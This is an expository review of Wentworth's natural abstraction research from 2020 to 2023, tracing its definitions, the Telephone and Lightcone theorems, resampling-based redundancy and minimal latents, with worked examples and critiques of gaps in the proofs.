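On AXRP in 2022, Wentworth gave another argument for convergence. An agent that wants to affect things far away can do so only through the information that gets there, so it has to care about the same summaries that a forecaster would use. This seems like a good argument when an agent's goals are distant. When asked which agents would converge, and how many, he said the mathematics didn't explicitly address agents yet.

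A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the success of science shows only that useful abstractions exist. For alignment to become much easier, the abstractions would have to be unique, so that people and AI systems share them. The commenter thought the existence of competing schools within a science was evidence against uniqueness. The definition provides a kind of uniqueness. Once X and the far-away variables are fixed, any two minimal summaries contain the same information, as energy and temperature do for the gas in the box. But two minds that divide the world into different chunks, or care about different distances, can have different summaries without either being wrong.

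*Alignment By Default* applied these ideas to human values. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He suggested that if developers trained such a system further on flawed human feedback, using its existing concept of human values might be easier than modeling the flaws. The feedback would have to be accurate enough to point to that concept without revealing the process that produced the feedback, and he conceded that this might not be possible. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term.

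In later comments he complained that nearly everyone had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, the trees and people that humans care about. He was fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. The confusion was understandable, since the 70% in the original post was for the values.

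### What the definition left open

The definition gives a summary for any chunk X, however arbitrary. On AXRP, Filan mentioned an object that philosophers discuss, made of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and someone's hat. Wentworth agreed that it isn't a good abstraction, but the equation doesn't rule it out as a choice of X. In slides for a later talk, also called *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he says that we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional. This asserts that good chunks exist but doesn't give a way to find them.

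The choice of X can completely change the minimal summary. Suppose a computer encrypts a random message bit by adding a random key bit to it (so that 1 + 1 counts as 0) and sends the result far away. If X is the message bit alone, averaging over the nearby key makes the result independent of X, so the minimal summary is empty. The same is true if X is the key alone. If X is the message and the key together, the summary must contain one bit, the encrypted message.

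Wentworth wrote in March 2020 that the variables counted as nearby may depend on the application. They might be close in space or time, or form a Markov blanket. Filan illustrated the role of direction with a house that has one antenna broadcasting The Simpsons and another, pointing elsewhere, broadcasting the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth accepted that different directions can give different abstractions. He also had versions of the theory that consider all directions at once, in which the Simpsons episode belongs to the cone of air that carries the signal.

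Leaks are harder to deal with. A commenter on the March post brought up row hammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same rows of computer memory until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The exact charges were supposed to be irrelevant to anything software does. In a discussion of software under *Public Static*, Wentworth said that anything that accesses an object's internal details counts as close to it, so the abstraction fails there. That usage is reasonable, but if "close" just means "wherever the abstraction fails", the cheating problem from December 2019 returns. His requirement that a summary not be too sensitive to the meaning of "far away" would help, but he gave no measure of sensitivity.

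Calculating the summary directly requires averaging over every possible state of the nearby variables. Just 100 on/off variables have about 10³⁰ states. Wentworth acknowledged in 2021 that brute force was not tractable even in a reasonably complex simulation. He had noted in 2020 that the summary with the least information may also be inconvenient to calculate with.

If the equation P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) has to hold exactly, the summary f(X) keeps far too much information. Let X be a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let Y be X plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 10. Y contains only about 0.007 bits of information about X, but each value of X still gives a slightly different distribution for Y, so an exact summary has to record X to infinitely many decimal places. The definition needs some tolerance for error, and the 2020 posts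 don't include one. The proof for whole systems assumes that the equation holds exactly at every step, so it gives no bound on how small errors add up. Moving further away doesn't solve the problem either, because after a hundred such additions of noise the result still contains about 0.00007 bits of information about X.

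## 2021: the Telephone Theorem and the attempt to measure abstractions

Wentworth's 2020 definition gave him no practical way to calculate an abstraction. On 6 April 2021, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* announced a project to find one. His goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes an environment, finds its abstractions and writes them out in a standard format. He could then test the hypothesis by applying the algorithm to the real world and checking whether people recognise the abstractions it finds.

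### Three claims and three experiments

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims and proposed a type of experiment for each.

| Claim | Experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Abstractability: the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system | Simulate something realistic in detail and count the dimensions of the information that reaches distant parts |
| Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | Run the same kind of simulation and check whether people recognise the summaries |
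| Convergence: many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries | Train models in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them |

He considered convergence the most mathematical of the three. Ideally a theorem would specify which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, but he wasn't yet sure what it should look like. He planned to train models, see what they learned, build a theory that fitted the results, and test it on new cases.

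All of this depended on a practical algorithm, since brute-force averaging over everything in between was infeasible. In general, working out what one part of a system reveals about a distant part is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle when even finding one may be very slow. The answer can also be too large to write down. If a chunk of a chair consists of 100 patches of wood, each with ten possible states, a full table of probabilities for that chunk has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth assumed that a more compact format must exist, since human brains can represent chairs.

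A later reviewer of the announcement asked what would count as success or failure. The question was fair, because if the thermometer returned something nobody recognised, the hypothesis could be false, or the algorithm or the definition behind it could be wrong. A commenter had doubts about counting dimensions, because one more variable nearly always improves the predictions a little. For example, the ideal gas law needs only a few numbers, but also tracking the air currents in the box would make its predictions slightly better. The commenter suggested asking instead how much information each extra variable adds.

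Another commenter pointed out that people can develop very different concepts for the same task. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia track their progress by imagining how a third island, sometimes one that doesn't exist, moves against the stars. They find Western maps very hard to understand, and some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for a refuge in emergencies. In the same discussion, Wentworth said that minds may well use different natural abstractions. Islanders near the equator, for example, have no use for a concept of snow. He claimed, without a proof, that there are gaps between the possible abstractions, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have concepts that are almost but not quite the same.

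### The linear experiment

Nine days after the announcement, Wentworth published a first experiment, *Computing Natural Abstractions*, on a system simple enough for exact matrix calculations. Each variable in the system is a weighted sum of its parents in a Bayes net, plus independent normal noise. He suggested picturing a solid object whose molecules push on each other elastically while heat jostles them.

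Wentworth laid out the network's 50,000 variables on a flat surface and linked neighbours in a mesh of triangles, so that most pairs were many steps apart, as most things in physical space are. He drew the weights at random from a normal distribution with a variance of ⅔. He picked neighbourhoods far apart in the mesh and asked how many numbers it takes to summarise everything in one neighbourhood that is relevant to another. The first two neighbourhoods had 109 and 129 variables.

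In a system like this, the number of summary variables needed can be calculated from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each variable in one neighbourhood varies together with each variable in the other. If the neighbourhoods shared only one underlying quantity, every entry would be a number for its row times a number for its column. Singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of tables of this form and gives the size of each, called its singular value. One summary variable is needed for each singular value above zero.

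| Singular value | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| Second | 122 | 59 billion |
| Third | 0.19 | 251 million |
| Fourth | 0.001 | 2,239 |
| Fifth | 0.0002 | 14.6 |

Wentworth did not trust values more than about 10⁸ times smaller than the largest, because rounding errors could produce them. He concluded that neighbourhoods 1 and 2 needed at most seven summary variables, and probably about three. For neighbourhoods 1 and 3 he got at most eight, and again probably about three. The two comparisons also found nearly the same patterns in neighbourhood 1, with correlations of around 0.996 for the first two patterns. He had hoped for this in 2020, when he required that a summary not depend too much on what counts as far away. Other runs usually gave similar results, sometimes with two, four or five summary variables.

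He checked whether he had merely rediscovered the Markov blanket, the variables on a neighbourhood's edge that already separate its interior from everything else. When he enlarged a neighbourhood step by step, the number of edge variables grew but the number of summary variables stayed flat. He also tried random graphs where nearly all variables are only a few steps apart. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched each other less reliably, but the result was still better than he had expected.

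Wentworth chose weights at the boundary between two cases. When weights are low, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and when they are high, one giant shared pattern dominates the system. He argued that a system that abstracts well at this boundary should abstract well everywhere.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because singular values measure covariance, not information. Suppose two neighbourhoods share two independent quantities exactly, one with a standard deviation of a million and the other of 1. The singular values are 10¹² and 1, so by Wentworth's criterion the second shared quantity looks like rounding error. The 2020 definition had no tolerance for error, so the computer's precision in effect set one, and this may have hidden some shared information.

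The patterns he compared are not quite the summaries either. For example, a neighbourhood might have two variables, one that is a signal plus some noise and one that is the same noise alone. Only the first correlates with a distant copy of the signal, so the method picks out the first. But the best summary is the first minus the second, which removes the noise. This doesn't affect the number of summary variables, but it means the 0.996 correlations are only indirect evidence that the summaries were the same.

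A reader asked whether the summary could be found by looking only at the main patterns of variation inside a neighbourhood. Wentworth thought this would roughly work if the neighbourhood was big enough to contain chunks that were far apart, because information that travels a long way inside it will probably travel beyond it. The reader suspected that the method would work less well for designed systems, since engineers often remove redundancy.

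### Why the measurements stopped

Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating them as approximately linear within each small region. His September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that this failed sooner than he expected, because looking at small regions doesn't show what information chaos wipes out.

His earlier example with binary digits shows why. Suppose the starting state is a binary number between 0 and 1. One system doubles it at every step. Another doubles it and then drops any 1 that has moved in front of the point. Both systems double small differences at each step, so they have the same linear approximation almost everywhere. But the first system keeps the leading digits of the starting state and only shifts them to the left, while the second loses one digit per step because it folds back on itself. We can see this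 folding only if we look at the whole range of states.

Wentworth thought natural abstractions were mostly summaries of whatever chaos leaves intact, so he couldn't ignore chaos. He therefore gave up the quick cycle of engineering, experiment and theory he had planned and returned to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". He tried to generalise two tools physicists already had for summarising chaotic systems: conserved quantities and the exponential family of distributions.

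### The Telephone Theorem

His work on conserved quantities led to *The Telephone Theorem*, which he posted on 31 August 2021. He had found the main step earlier but dropped it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he noticed that information has to level off as it passes outwards through them, and that this was the condition he had already studied.

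In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message along a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions. Each version depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. In a physical version, M₀ might be the state of a toaster, M₁ the state of a layer of air around it, and M₂ that of the next layer out. Anything that gets from the toaster to the rest of the kitchen has to cross every layer. The sequence can also run through time, as with successive states of the gas in a box.

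The proof compares the information about M₀ in two neighbouring messages. Write I(A; B | C) for the information that A and B share once C is known. The information that Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ together contain about M₀ can be split up in two ways:

I(M₀; Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ) + I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ)

I(M₀; Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The last term of the first line is zero, because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ. Subtracting one line from the other therefore gives

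I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0

The information about the original message can therefore never rise. It can't fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit, and the loss per step must shrink towards zero.

Now suppose that a step loses nothing. Then Mₙ adds nothing about M₀ to someone who knows Mₙ₊₁, and Mₙ₊₁ adds nothing to someone who knows Mₙ. So for any two messages that can occur together,

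P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the whole distribution on the left, meaning all the probabilities that someone who has heard Mₙ would give to the possible original messages. Let fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) be the distribution on the right. Then

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. The function fₙ also carries everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀, since someone who already has the probabilities of M₀ given Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ itself. Conversely, if two functions are always equal and carry all the information about M₀, the step loses none of it.

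For example, the original message might be two fair bits. At each step, the first bit stays the same and the second flips with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit differs from its original value with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Steps | Chance that the second bit is wrong | Information about the original message, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.531 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.320 |
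| 5 | 0.336 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 1.008 |
| 20 | 0.494 | 1.0001 |

The limit is 1 bit, and the first bit carries all of it. The conserved quantities in the box of gas correspond to the first bit.

He summed up the result as "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost", but this applies only in the long run. For example, if M₀ is the identity of a trick coin, M₁ is a single flip, and everyone after that repeats the result exactly, then 0.47 of the original 1 bit is lost at the first step and the other 0.53 bits last forever. People can also still recover a message by asking the speaker to repeat it. This is consistent with the theorem because the speaker's memory is then part of the layer, so the information never left the chain.

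Conservation can also emerge gradually. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut has an independent error, so no string exactly matches the one it was copied from. But the number of strings doubles each time, so each generation's new errors cancel out more in the average length, which barely changes from one late generation to the next. If each cut has a standard error of 1 mm, the standard error of the average never exceeds 1 mm. If the original length had a standard deviation of 2 mm and followed a normal distribution, at least 1.16 bits of information about it survive. With only one copy per generation, 0.03 bits would be left after a hundred cuts. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit is an average of this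 kind.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem's biggest limitation is that it concerns an infinite chain. A real toaster is a finite distance from the thermometer across the kitchen, and we can't tell from the theorem whether that is far enough. The total loss can't exceed the information at the start, so in the two-bit example, fewer than 200 steps can lose more than 0.01 bits each. But we can't tell from this bound which steps those are, and many small losses can still add up.

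If the second bit flips with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the first step loses only about 0.0015 bits, and later steps lose less. After 1,000 steps the message still contains 1.56 bits, so keeping only the perfectly conserved bit discards more than a third of the available information. After 10,000 steps it discards almost nothing. The theorem gives the same limit for both flip probabilities and provides no usable bound on the error at any particular distance.

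The written proof also has a gap. It derives the constraint for a step that loses nothing, but in the two-bit example every step loses something. A long comment under *The Telephone Theorem* pointed out that information might converge slowly without ever becoming constant, and that the post had no proof or precise statement for that case. (The outside review *Natural Abstractions* later included a formal proof of the theorem.)

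The same commenter found the mathematics "pretty tautological". The function in the proof is just the listener's probabilities for the original message, which always contain everything the listener knows about it. The commenter thought Wentworth wanted to replace these probabilities with quantities like temperature or pressure, and saw no general way to find such quantities. The criticism seems right about the proof. Wentworth's practical defence was that searching for functions that stay equal from layer to layer means solving equations, which is much easier than averaging over every state in between.

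The theorem also does not show that the conserved summary is small. If computers copy a photograph perfectly a million times, the summary includes every pixel. Wentworth told a reader that he hoped to find simple, common conditions that would limit the summary's size.

Wentworth's version of the gas example relies on quantum uncertainty, which chaos then amplifies. In classical mechanics, the exact positions and velocities at one moment determine those at every earlier and later moment, so the complete state of the gas never loses any information about its starting state, and the theorem allows for this. An observer with imprecise instruments does lose information even in the classical case, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to their readings, because a single imprecise reading doesn't screen off the earlier ones.

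The commenter also worried about which end of the chain gets summarised. The theorem fixes M₀ and describes what distant layers reveal about it, but the 2020 definition requires a summary of the nearby object that is good enough for predicting anything far away. In the string example, the average summarises a late generation, but that doesn't mean we can discard any detail about the first string, since its exact length still affects every later generation.

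### Small summaries and the exponential family

Wentworth's other result generalises the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which dates from the 1930s and concerns estimating unknown parameters Θ from independent measurements of the same kind. Roughly, a summary of fixed size can contain everything relevant to Θ, however many measurements come in, only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family, meaning it has the form P(x | Θ) = h(x) exp(f(Θ) · g(x)) / Z(Θ). The summary is then the sum of the features g(x) over all the measurements. For a normal distribution, the features are the measurement and its square. Wentworth extended this to variables that affect each other, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarise everything relevant to Θ, then fewer than k²D variables can depart from the exponential form, where k is the size of the largest Markov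 blanket around a single variable. In a circuit of simple logic gates k can be 6, so a summary of ten numbers allows fewer than 360 exceptions, which is negligible among a million variables. Conversely, distributions of this form have a compact summary, the sum of their features. This made the exponential family a natural place to look for low-dimensional abstractions, but the theorem assumes that a small summary exists rather than proving it.

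*Sufficient statistic paradox* (Cook, 2020) describes a puzzle that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw in the classical theorem. Statisticians have to reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers, but the theorem suggests that this is impossible unless nature follows very special laws that nobody really believes in. One of Diaconis's solutions is that the theorem doesn't apply to summaries that are only approximately complete. Wentworth instead took the success of small summaries as a reason to expect the exponential form almost everywhere. He thought his proof would extend to approximate summaries, but he didn't work out how. Until someone does, Diaconis's point also applies to Wentworth's version, since abstractions of real objects are always approximate.

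### The position in September 2021

When Wentworth reviewed the project on 20 September, he had the linear example and two theorems. He didn't yet have a program that could extract abstractions from a realistic simulation, so he couldn't run the main experiments. He was most excited about the Telephone Theorem because physicists had used conserved quantities mainly to predict long-term behavior, and the theorem extended the idea to distance in any direction.

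The two theorems also seemed to fit together. In statistical mechanics, the features in an exponential distribution are conserved quantities such as energy. Wentworth guessed that the same was true in general, and that an abstraction X_H of a detailed system X_L would have roughly this form:

P(X_L, X_H) = (1/Z) · exp(g(X_H) · Σ fᵢ(X_L)) · P(X_L | X_H⁰) · P(X_H)

Each fᵢ depends on only a few neighbouring variables, and X_H⁰ is a fixed reference value of the abstraction. In the reference distribution P(X_L | X_H⁰), distant parts of the system carry no information about each other, so the exponential term accounts for all the information they share. For a gas, X_H could be the temperature, fᵢ the energy of a single molecule, and the sum the total energy. Wentworth expected a small number of exceptions. He had a rough argument that needed extra assumptions, but no general proof.

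A system also has a huge number of possible sequences of layers, each with its own conserved quantities. Wentworth hoped this formula would compress them, because the quantities for any sequence would be partial sums of the same fᵢ. He planned to work out which averages can survive over long distances, prove or disprove the formula, and then write an algorithm to find the fᵢ in a simulation. One reader directed him to the physicist Jim Crutchfield, who had already studied how to compress a dynamical system by grouping pasts that have the same implications for the future.

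Wentworth ended the September update by saying he felt "very close" to the first big milestone, a program that takes a detailed simulation and outputs its natural abstractions. A reviewer of the update praised him for keeping people informed but expected its contents to change and advised most readers to wait for the final report.

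## 2022 to mid-2023: abstraction as redundant information

The conserved quantities in Wentworth's 2021 work depended on the route that information took, and he had no single summary for all routes. In February 2022, *Abstractions as Redundant Information* replaced distance with redundancy. If information about an object reaches many distant places, an observer can recover it from any of them. We can test for this redundancy without first choosing a direction or a far region.

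One of Wentworth's examples is a gear in a gearbox. From a patch of a hundred or so atoms on its surface, one can estimate how fast the gear is turning, and then predict the average motion of every other patch. Another example, which doesn't depend on distance, is the concept of a pencil. Someone can learn from one pencil that pencils are made of wood around a graphite core, and apply this to the rest. Wentworth first noticed that the Telephone Theorem requires redundancy, then found a way to define it, and only afterwards saw this simple intuition behind it.

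*Natural Abstractions* later called this proposal the Redundant Information Hypothesis, to separate it from the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

The definition uses a procedure called resampling. Start with variables X1, …, Xn and one set of values drawn from their joint distribution. Then repeat the following step many times: pick a variable at random, throw away its value, and draw a new one from

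P(Xi | the current values of all the other variables)

X(0) denotes the starting values and X(t) the values after t steps. The redundant information is the information about X(0) that X(t) still contains when t is very large.

Suppose there are ten variables, each consisting of a fair bit S that all ten share and a private fair bit Bi that is independent of everything else. The system holds 11 bits in total. If we discard X1 and redraw it given the other nine variables, the new X1 has the same S, because the others still contain it, but its private bit is a new coin toss, because they contain no information about B1. If we repeat this with a variable chosen uniformly at random at each step, on average about 3.5 of the original private bits have not been redrawn after ten steps, and about 0.05 after fifty, so only S survives in the long run.

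Statisticians use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the starting values to stop affecting the samples as soon as possible, but in large models this can take an impractically long time. Wentworth wanted to know which information about the starting values lasts.

The copies must be very accurate for information to survive repeated redraws. In another of his examples, X1 is a coin toss and X2 is a written record of it. If the record is perfect, redrawing either variable from the other always gives the original value. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after eleven redraws the pair contains less than 0.01 bits of information about its starting state.

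Many imperfect copies can preserve information, but only for a while. Wentworth considers a stick and N independent measurements of its length, each with a standard error σ. He repeatedly redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. In each round the average measurement drifts by about σ√(2/N), and after T rounds it has typically drifted by σ√(2T/N). With 10,000 measurements and a standard error of 1 mm, that is 0.14 mm after 100 rounds and 14 mm after a million. The length is therefore preserved while the measurements far outnumber the rounds, and lost once the reverse is true.

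This is a problem for the definition because, in any finite system where every combination of values is possible, nothing survives if the procedure runs long enough. Wentworth therefore considered infinitely large systems, but the answer can then depend on whether the number of variables or the number of steps goes to infinity first. He mostly ignored this difficulty and hoped a mathematician would sort it out. He aimed for "physics-level rigor" and expected the proofs to contain subtle errors that someone could fix.

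### One summary for every route

Wentworth sketched proofs of two theorems about resampling. According to the first, if each variable in a network interacts directly only with its neighbours, this remains true once we know X(0), and therefore know everything that resampling conserves. For the gear, this means that once we know the overall rotation, the remaining vibration of each piece of metal depends directly only on the pieces next to it.

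The proof uses the idea that after a very long run, another redraw doesn't change the distribution of X(t) given X(0). Each redraw of a variable depends only on its neighbours, so the variable must be independent of everything else given those neighbours, even when X(0) is also known. The Hammersley-Clifford theorem, a standard result about such networks, then implies that the whole distribution factorises. The theorem's usual form assumes that all combinations of values are possible, but perfectly conserved quantities can rule some out, so this step needs more justification than the sketch provides.

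The second theorem connects resampling with distance. Let F(X) contain all the conserved information, and let B1, B2, … be any infinite sequence of nested layers that don't overlap. Then

I(B1; Bn | F(X)) → 0 as n grows

To prove this, Wentworth applied the Telephone Theorem to the distribution given X(0). Information that travels through many layers must, in the limit, be computable from each layer separately. If we resample a variable in one layer, the next layer still determines that information, so it survives resampling. It is therefore already part of F(X) and adds nothing new once F(X) is known. The same F works for every sequence of layers, so we don't need a separate summary for each one.

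Wentworth overstated the result when he called the first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis "now basically proven", provided the proofs held up. The claim is that the summary is small, and he acknowledged in the same passage that he hadn't addressed its size. A reader pointed out that the theorem assumes a suitable F, with no argument that a low-dimensional one exists in any realistic setting. In an infinite system, even the amount of conserved information could be infinite.

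The reader also worried about where the probabilities come from. If the probabilities describe what an observer knows, two observers could resample the variables differently and conserve different things. Much later, Wentworth and Lorell avoided this problem by assuming that the two agents already agree on the probabilities of the observables. The pencil example also assumes that someone has already divided the world into pencils, because each variable describes one pencil.

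Resampling can also conserve information that isn't redundant in the ordinary sense. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be their **xor**, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Any two of the three bits determine the third, so every redraw restores the old value and both bits of information last forever. Yet knowing one bit gives no information about either of the others. Information survives resampling if it can be recovered from the other variables together, whichever one is redrawn. The pencil example suggested a stronger condition, that any single variable is enough.

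Wentworth estimated that he could now calculate abstractions in time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of variables, so a system ten times as large would take about a thousand times as long. He ran no empirical tests because this was still too slow for the large models where he expected interesting results. However, he felt the hard part was over.

### Maximum entropy

In *Maxent and Abstractions* (18 May 2022), Wentworth considered what the distribution of the detailed state looks like to someone who knows only the abstraction, when most detail disappears. He expected a **maximum-entropy distribution**, which assumes as little as possible beyond certain known averages, and gave two partial arguments for this.

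Suppose all we know about a die is that its average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5. Many distributions have that average, including one where the die lands only on 4 and 5, equally often. The maximum-entropy distribution assumes the least beyond the average. It makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower one, from 5% for a one to 35% for a six. This ratio alone is enough to describe the change from a fair die.

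For a system X with a high-level summary H, the proposed form is

P(X | H) = (1/Z) · P(X) · exp(λ(H) · Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ, parents of Xᵢ))

Each feature fᵢ involves one variable and its parents in the Bayes net, λ corresponds to the ratio, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting point P(X) is the system's ordinary distribution, like the fair die in the example. The formula resembles Wentworth's guess of September 2021, with P(X) in place of his reference distribution.

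Wentworth's first argument again uses the game of Telephone. Each listener's beliefs about the original message are an average over what the previous player might have believed. Averaging distributions tends to spread them out, so uncertainty generally rises along the line. Some expected values never change, though, and he thought uncertainty would rise until it was as high as those values allow.

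Wentworth called this argument handwavy, although he checked the result by computer on small systems. It is also unclear how much the result would rule out, because almost any distribution fits the formula if there is one feature for every possible state. The formula is informative only if a few features are enough. Wentworth also identified a related weakness. Messages pass along a single line, so the argument cannot show that the features are sums of small local terms.

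The second argument uses resampling to get the local terms. The final state X must have the same conserved quantities as the starting state but is otherwise random:

P(X | X(0)) = (1/Z) · P(X) if F(X) = F(X(0)), and 0 otherwise

This distribution still has the structure of the original network, by the theorem about neighbours. If F is also much smaller than X, which was still an assumption, Wentworth's generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from 2021 gives roughly the exponential form, with a few exceptions. The resampling formula differs slightly from the exponential one because it fixes each total exactly rather than only on average. The difference hardly matters for a large gas, but showing the same for other systems needs a separate argument.

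Wentworth was more concerned about approximation. In the limit of perfect conservation and infinite distance, the information that survives resampling is the information relevant far away. He didn't know whether the two still matched in real systems, which are finite. He also had no efficient way to calculate and compare the two in a large system.

When a commenter asked what the result would be good for, he replied that it would mainly make abstractions easier to find and use, because a researcher would only have to find the features instead of averaging over all the detail. *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* (1 February 2023) described the maximum-entropy form as intuitively obvious, though hard to prove in general. Three and a half months later, Wentworth wrote that he didn't think the version he had hoped for worked.

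### The smallest latent

In December 2022 Wentworth approached the problem by considering a mind, modeled as a Bayesian learner that has already worked out the probabilities of its observables X1, …, Xn but can choose which latents to explain them with. A latent Λ is acceptable if the observables are conditionally independent given Λ.

This condition alone is far too weak. A list of every fact about every tree makes the trees trivially independent, since nothing remains uncertain, but nobody would call that list the concept of a tree. Wentworth therefore looked for a **minimal latent** Λ*, an acceptable latent whose information about the observables is also contained in every other acceptable latent. In symbols, for any acceptable Λ there must be a joint distribution where

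P(Λ*, Λ, X1, …, Xn) = P(Λ*) · P(Λ | Λ*) · Π P(Xi | Λ)

In the example with shared and private bits, the minimal latent is S. The variables are independent given S, because only the private bits remain uncertain. Any acceptable latent must determine S, since two variables that both contain an uncertain S can't be independent. A learner could add private bits to its latent but couldn't leave out S. Unlike the earlier definitions, this gives a reason to expect different minds to share S.

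The minimal latent Λ* contains only information that is redundant across the observables. With two observables, X1 is itself an acceptable latent, like the first flip in the example of Quine's problem, and so is X2. Everything in Λ* must therefore be in both. With more observables, any list that leaves out just one is an acceptable latent, so Λ* must be recoverable from every such list. Redrawing one observable therefore never changes what we know about Λ*, and Λ* can depend only on quantities that resampling conserves. A minimal latent exists exactly when the observables are independent given this perfectly redundant information.

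Often the variables aren't independent given the perfectly redundant information. With ten flips of one of the trick coins from the bag, every sequence of heads and tails is possible, so nine flips never rule out either result for the tenth, and the perfectly redundant information is empty. But the flips aren't unconditionally independent, so there is no minimal latent. The coin's identity is clearly the latent we want, and it is almost perfectly redundant, since nine flips leave only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is, but the exact definition misses it.

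Wentworth fixed this by relaxing the independence condition for systems with infinitely many observables. Given Λ, any finite set of observables now has to be approximately independent of all but finitely many others. This makes sense for trees, since two trees of the same species may still resemble each other after we account for what trees have in common. It also removes a flaw in the original condition. If two trees share a perfectly redundant fact that no other tree reflects, the old minimal latent has to include it. The new condition excludes that fact because the latent must be recoverable even after we drop any finite set of trees.

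Wentworth argued that if each variable in a system has a limited number of neighbours, the relaxed minimal latent exists and matches his earlier definitions. Information can then reach infinitely many variables only by travelling far, so by the Telephone Theorem it must be highly redundant. He expected the result to hold without the limit on neighbours, but did not have even a sketch of a proof.

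He took the agreement between distance, redundancy and minimal latents as part of his main mathematical evidence that he was on the right track. The agreement is encouraging, but the three aren't very independent. His argument that the relaxed minimal latent exists relies on the resampling result, which relies on the Telephone Theorem, so a serious gap in the earlier work would affect all three.

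The new approach also takes the collection of observables as given, and one reader asked how the mind is supposed to choose it. Someone could group trees by species or by garden. Species can be grouped into genera, but nobody can recover the genera from summaries of gardens. The reader suspected that people and politics are similar, since governments and ideologies cut across each other. Another reader proposed training neural networks to find small latents that make their inputs independent, then checking whether different networks find the same ones. This would have tested convergence more directly than anything Wentworth had done by then.

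### The Lightcone Theorem

By 2023 Wentworth considered infinite limits the most immediate weakness of the theory. Adding error terms to the old proofs gave rather weak results, so he looked for a different starting point. *The Lightcone Theorem*, which he published on 15 May, uses resampling again, but for a finite number of steps. He thanked David Lorell for contributing to the ideas.

The sampler starts from X(0), a state drawn from the system's usual distribution, and runs for T steps to produce X. Each step redraws some variables that aren't neighbours of one another. Resampling preserves the distribution, so X has the same distribution as X(0) and can stand in for the system. The theorem is that, given X(0), any sets of variables in X that are at least 2T links apart are exactly independent. This surprised Wentworth, who would have expected it to hold only approximately, and only for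 large T.

In a long line of variables, each step can carry an influence at most one place. If T is 3, the final value at position 10 depends on the starting values at positions 7 to 13 and on random redraws at positions 8 to 12. The final value at position 16 depends on the starting values at positions 13 to 19 and on redraws at positions 14 to 18. The two final values share only the starting value at position 13, which we already know, so they are independent. The name comes from physics, where a light cone is everything that a signal from one event can reach.

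Wentworth's own proof is less direct. He picks a region and imagines that the sampler never redraws the ring of variables exactly T links away from that region. In this altered process, the frozen ring and X(0) together separate the region from everything outside the ring. The effect of freezing the ring spreads one link per step, so by the end it hasn't changed the region or anything at least 2T links away. The independence therefore also holds in the original process. A commenter suggested the shorter argument about overlapping influences, and Wentworth agreed that it probably works.

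Another commenter thought the theorem was obvious and asked why it should be a foundation for natural abstractions. If nothing except X(0) could have affected two variables, of course they are independent given X(0). Wentworth agreed that it is obvious in hindsight. For him the interesting part was the information in X(0) that *could* have affected the result but that noise wipes out along the way. He defined the latent as the function

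Λ = (x ↦ ln P(X = x | X(0)))

Λ contains everything in X(0) that is relevant to X and nothing else. Suppose we arrange the variables with shared and private bits in a line and redraw the odd positions, then the even ones. This replaces every private bit with a new draw, so Λ contains only the shared bits, S. Here the theorem's latent is exactly the abstraction we want, without taking an infinite limit.

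If the number of steps, T, is zero, X is the same as X(0) and Λ contains every detail of the system. More steps remove more detail, but variables must then be farther apart for the theorem to guarantee independence. If no two variables are 2T links apart, it guarantees nothing. The theorem also brings back the reliance on distance that redundancy had avoided, so it doesn't help with a collection of pencils that have no particular arrangement in space.

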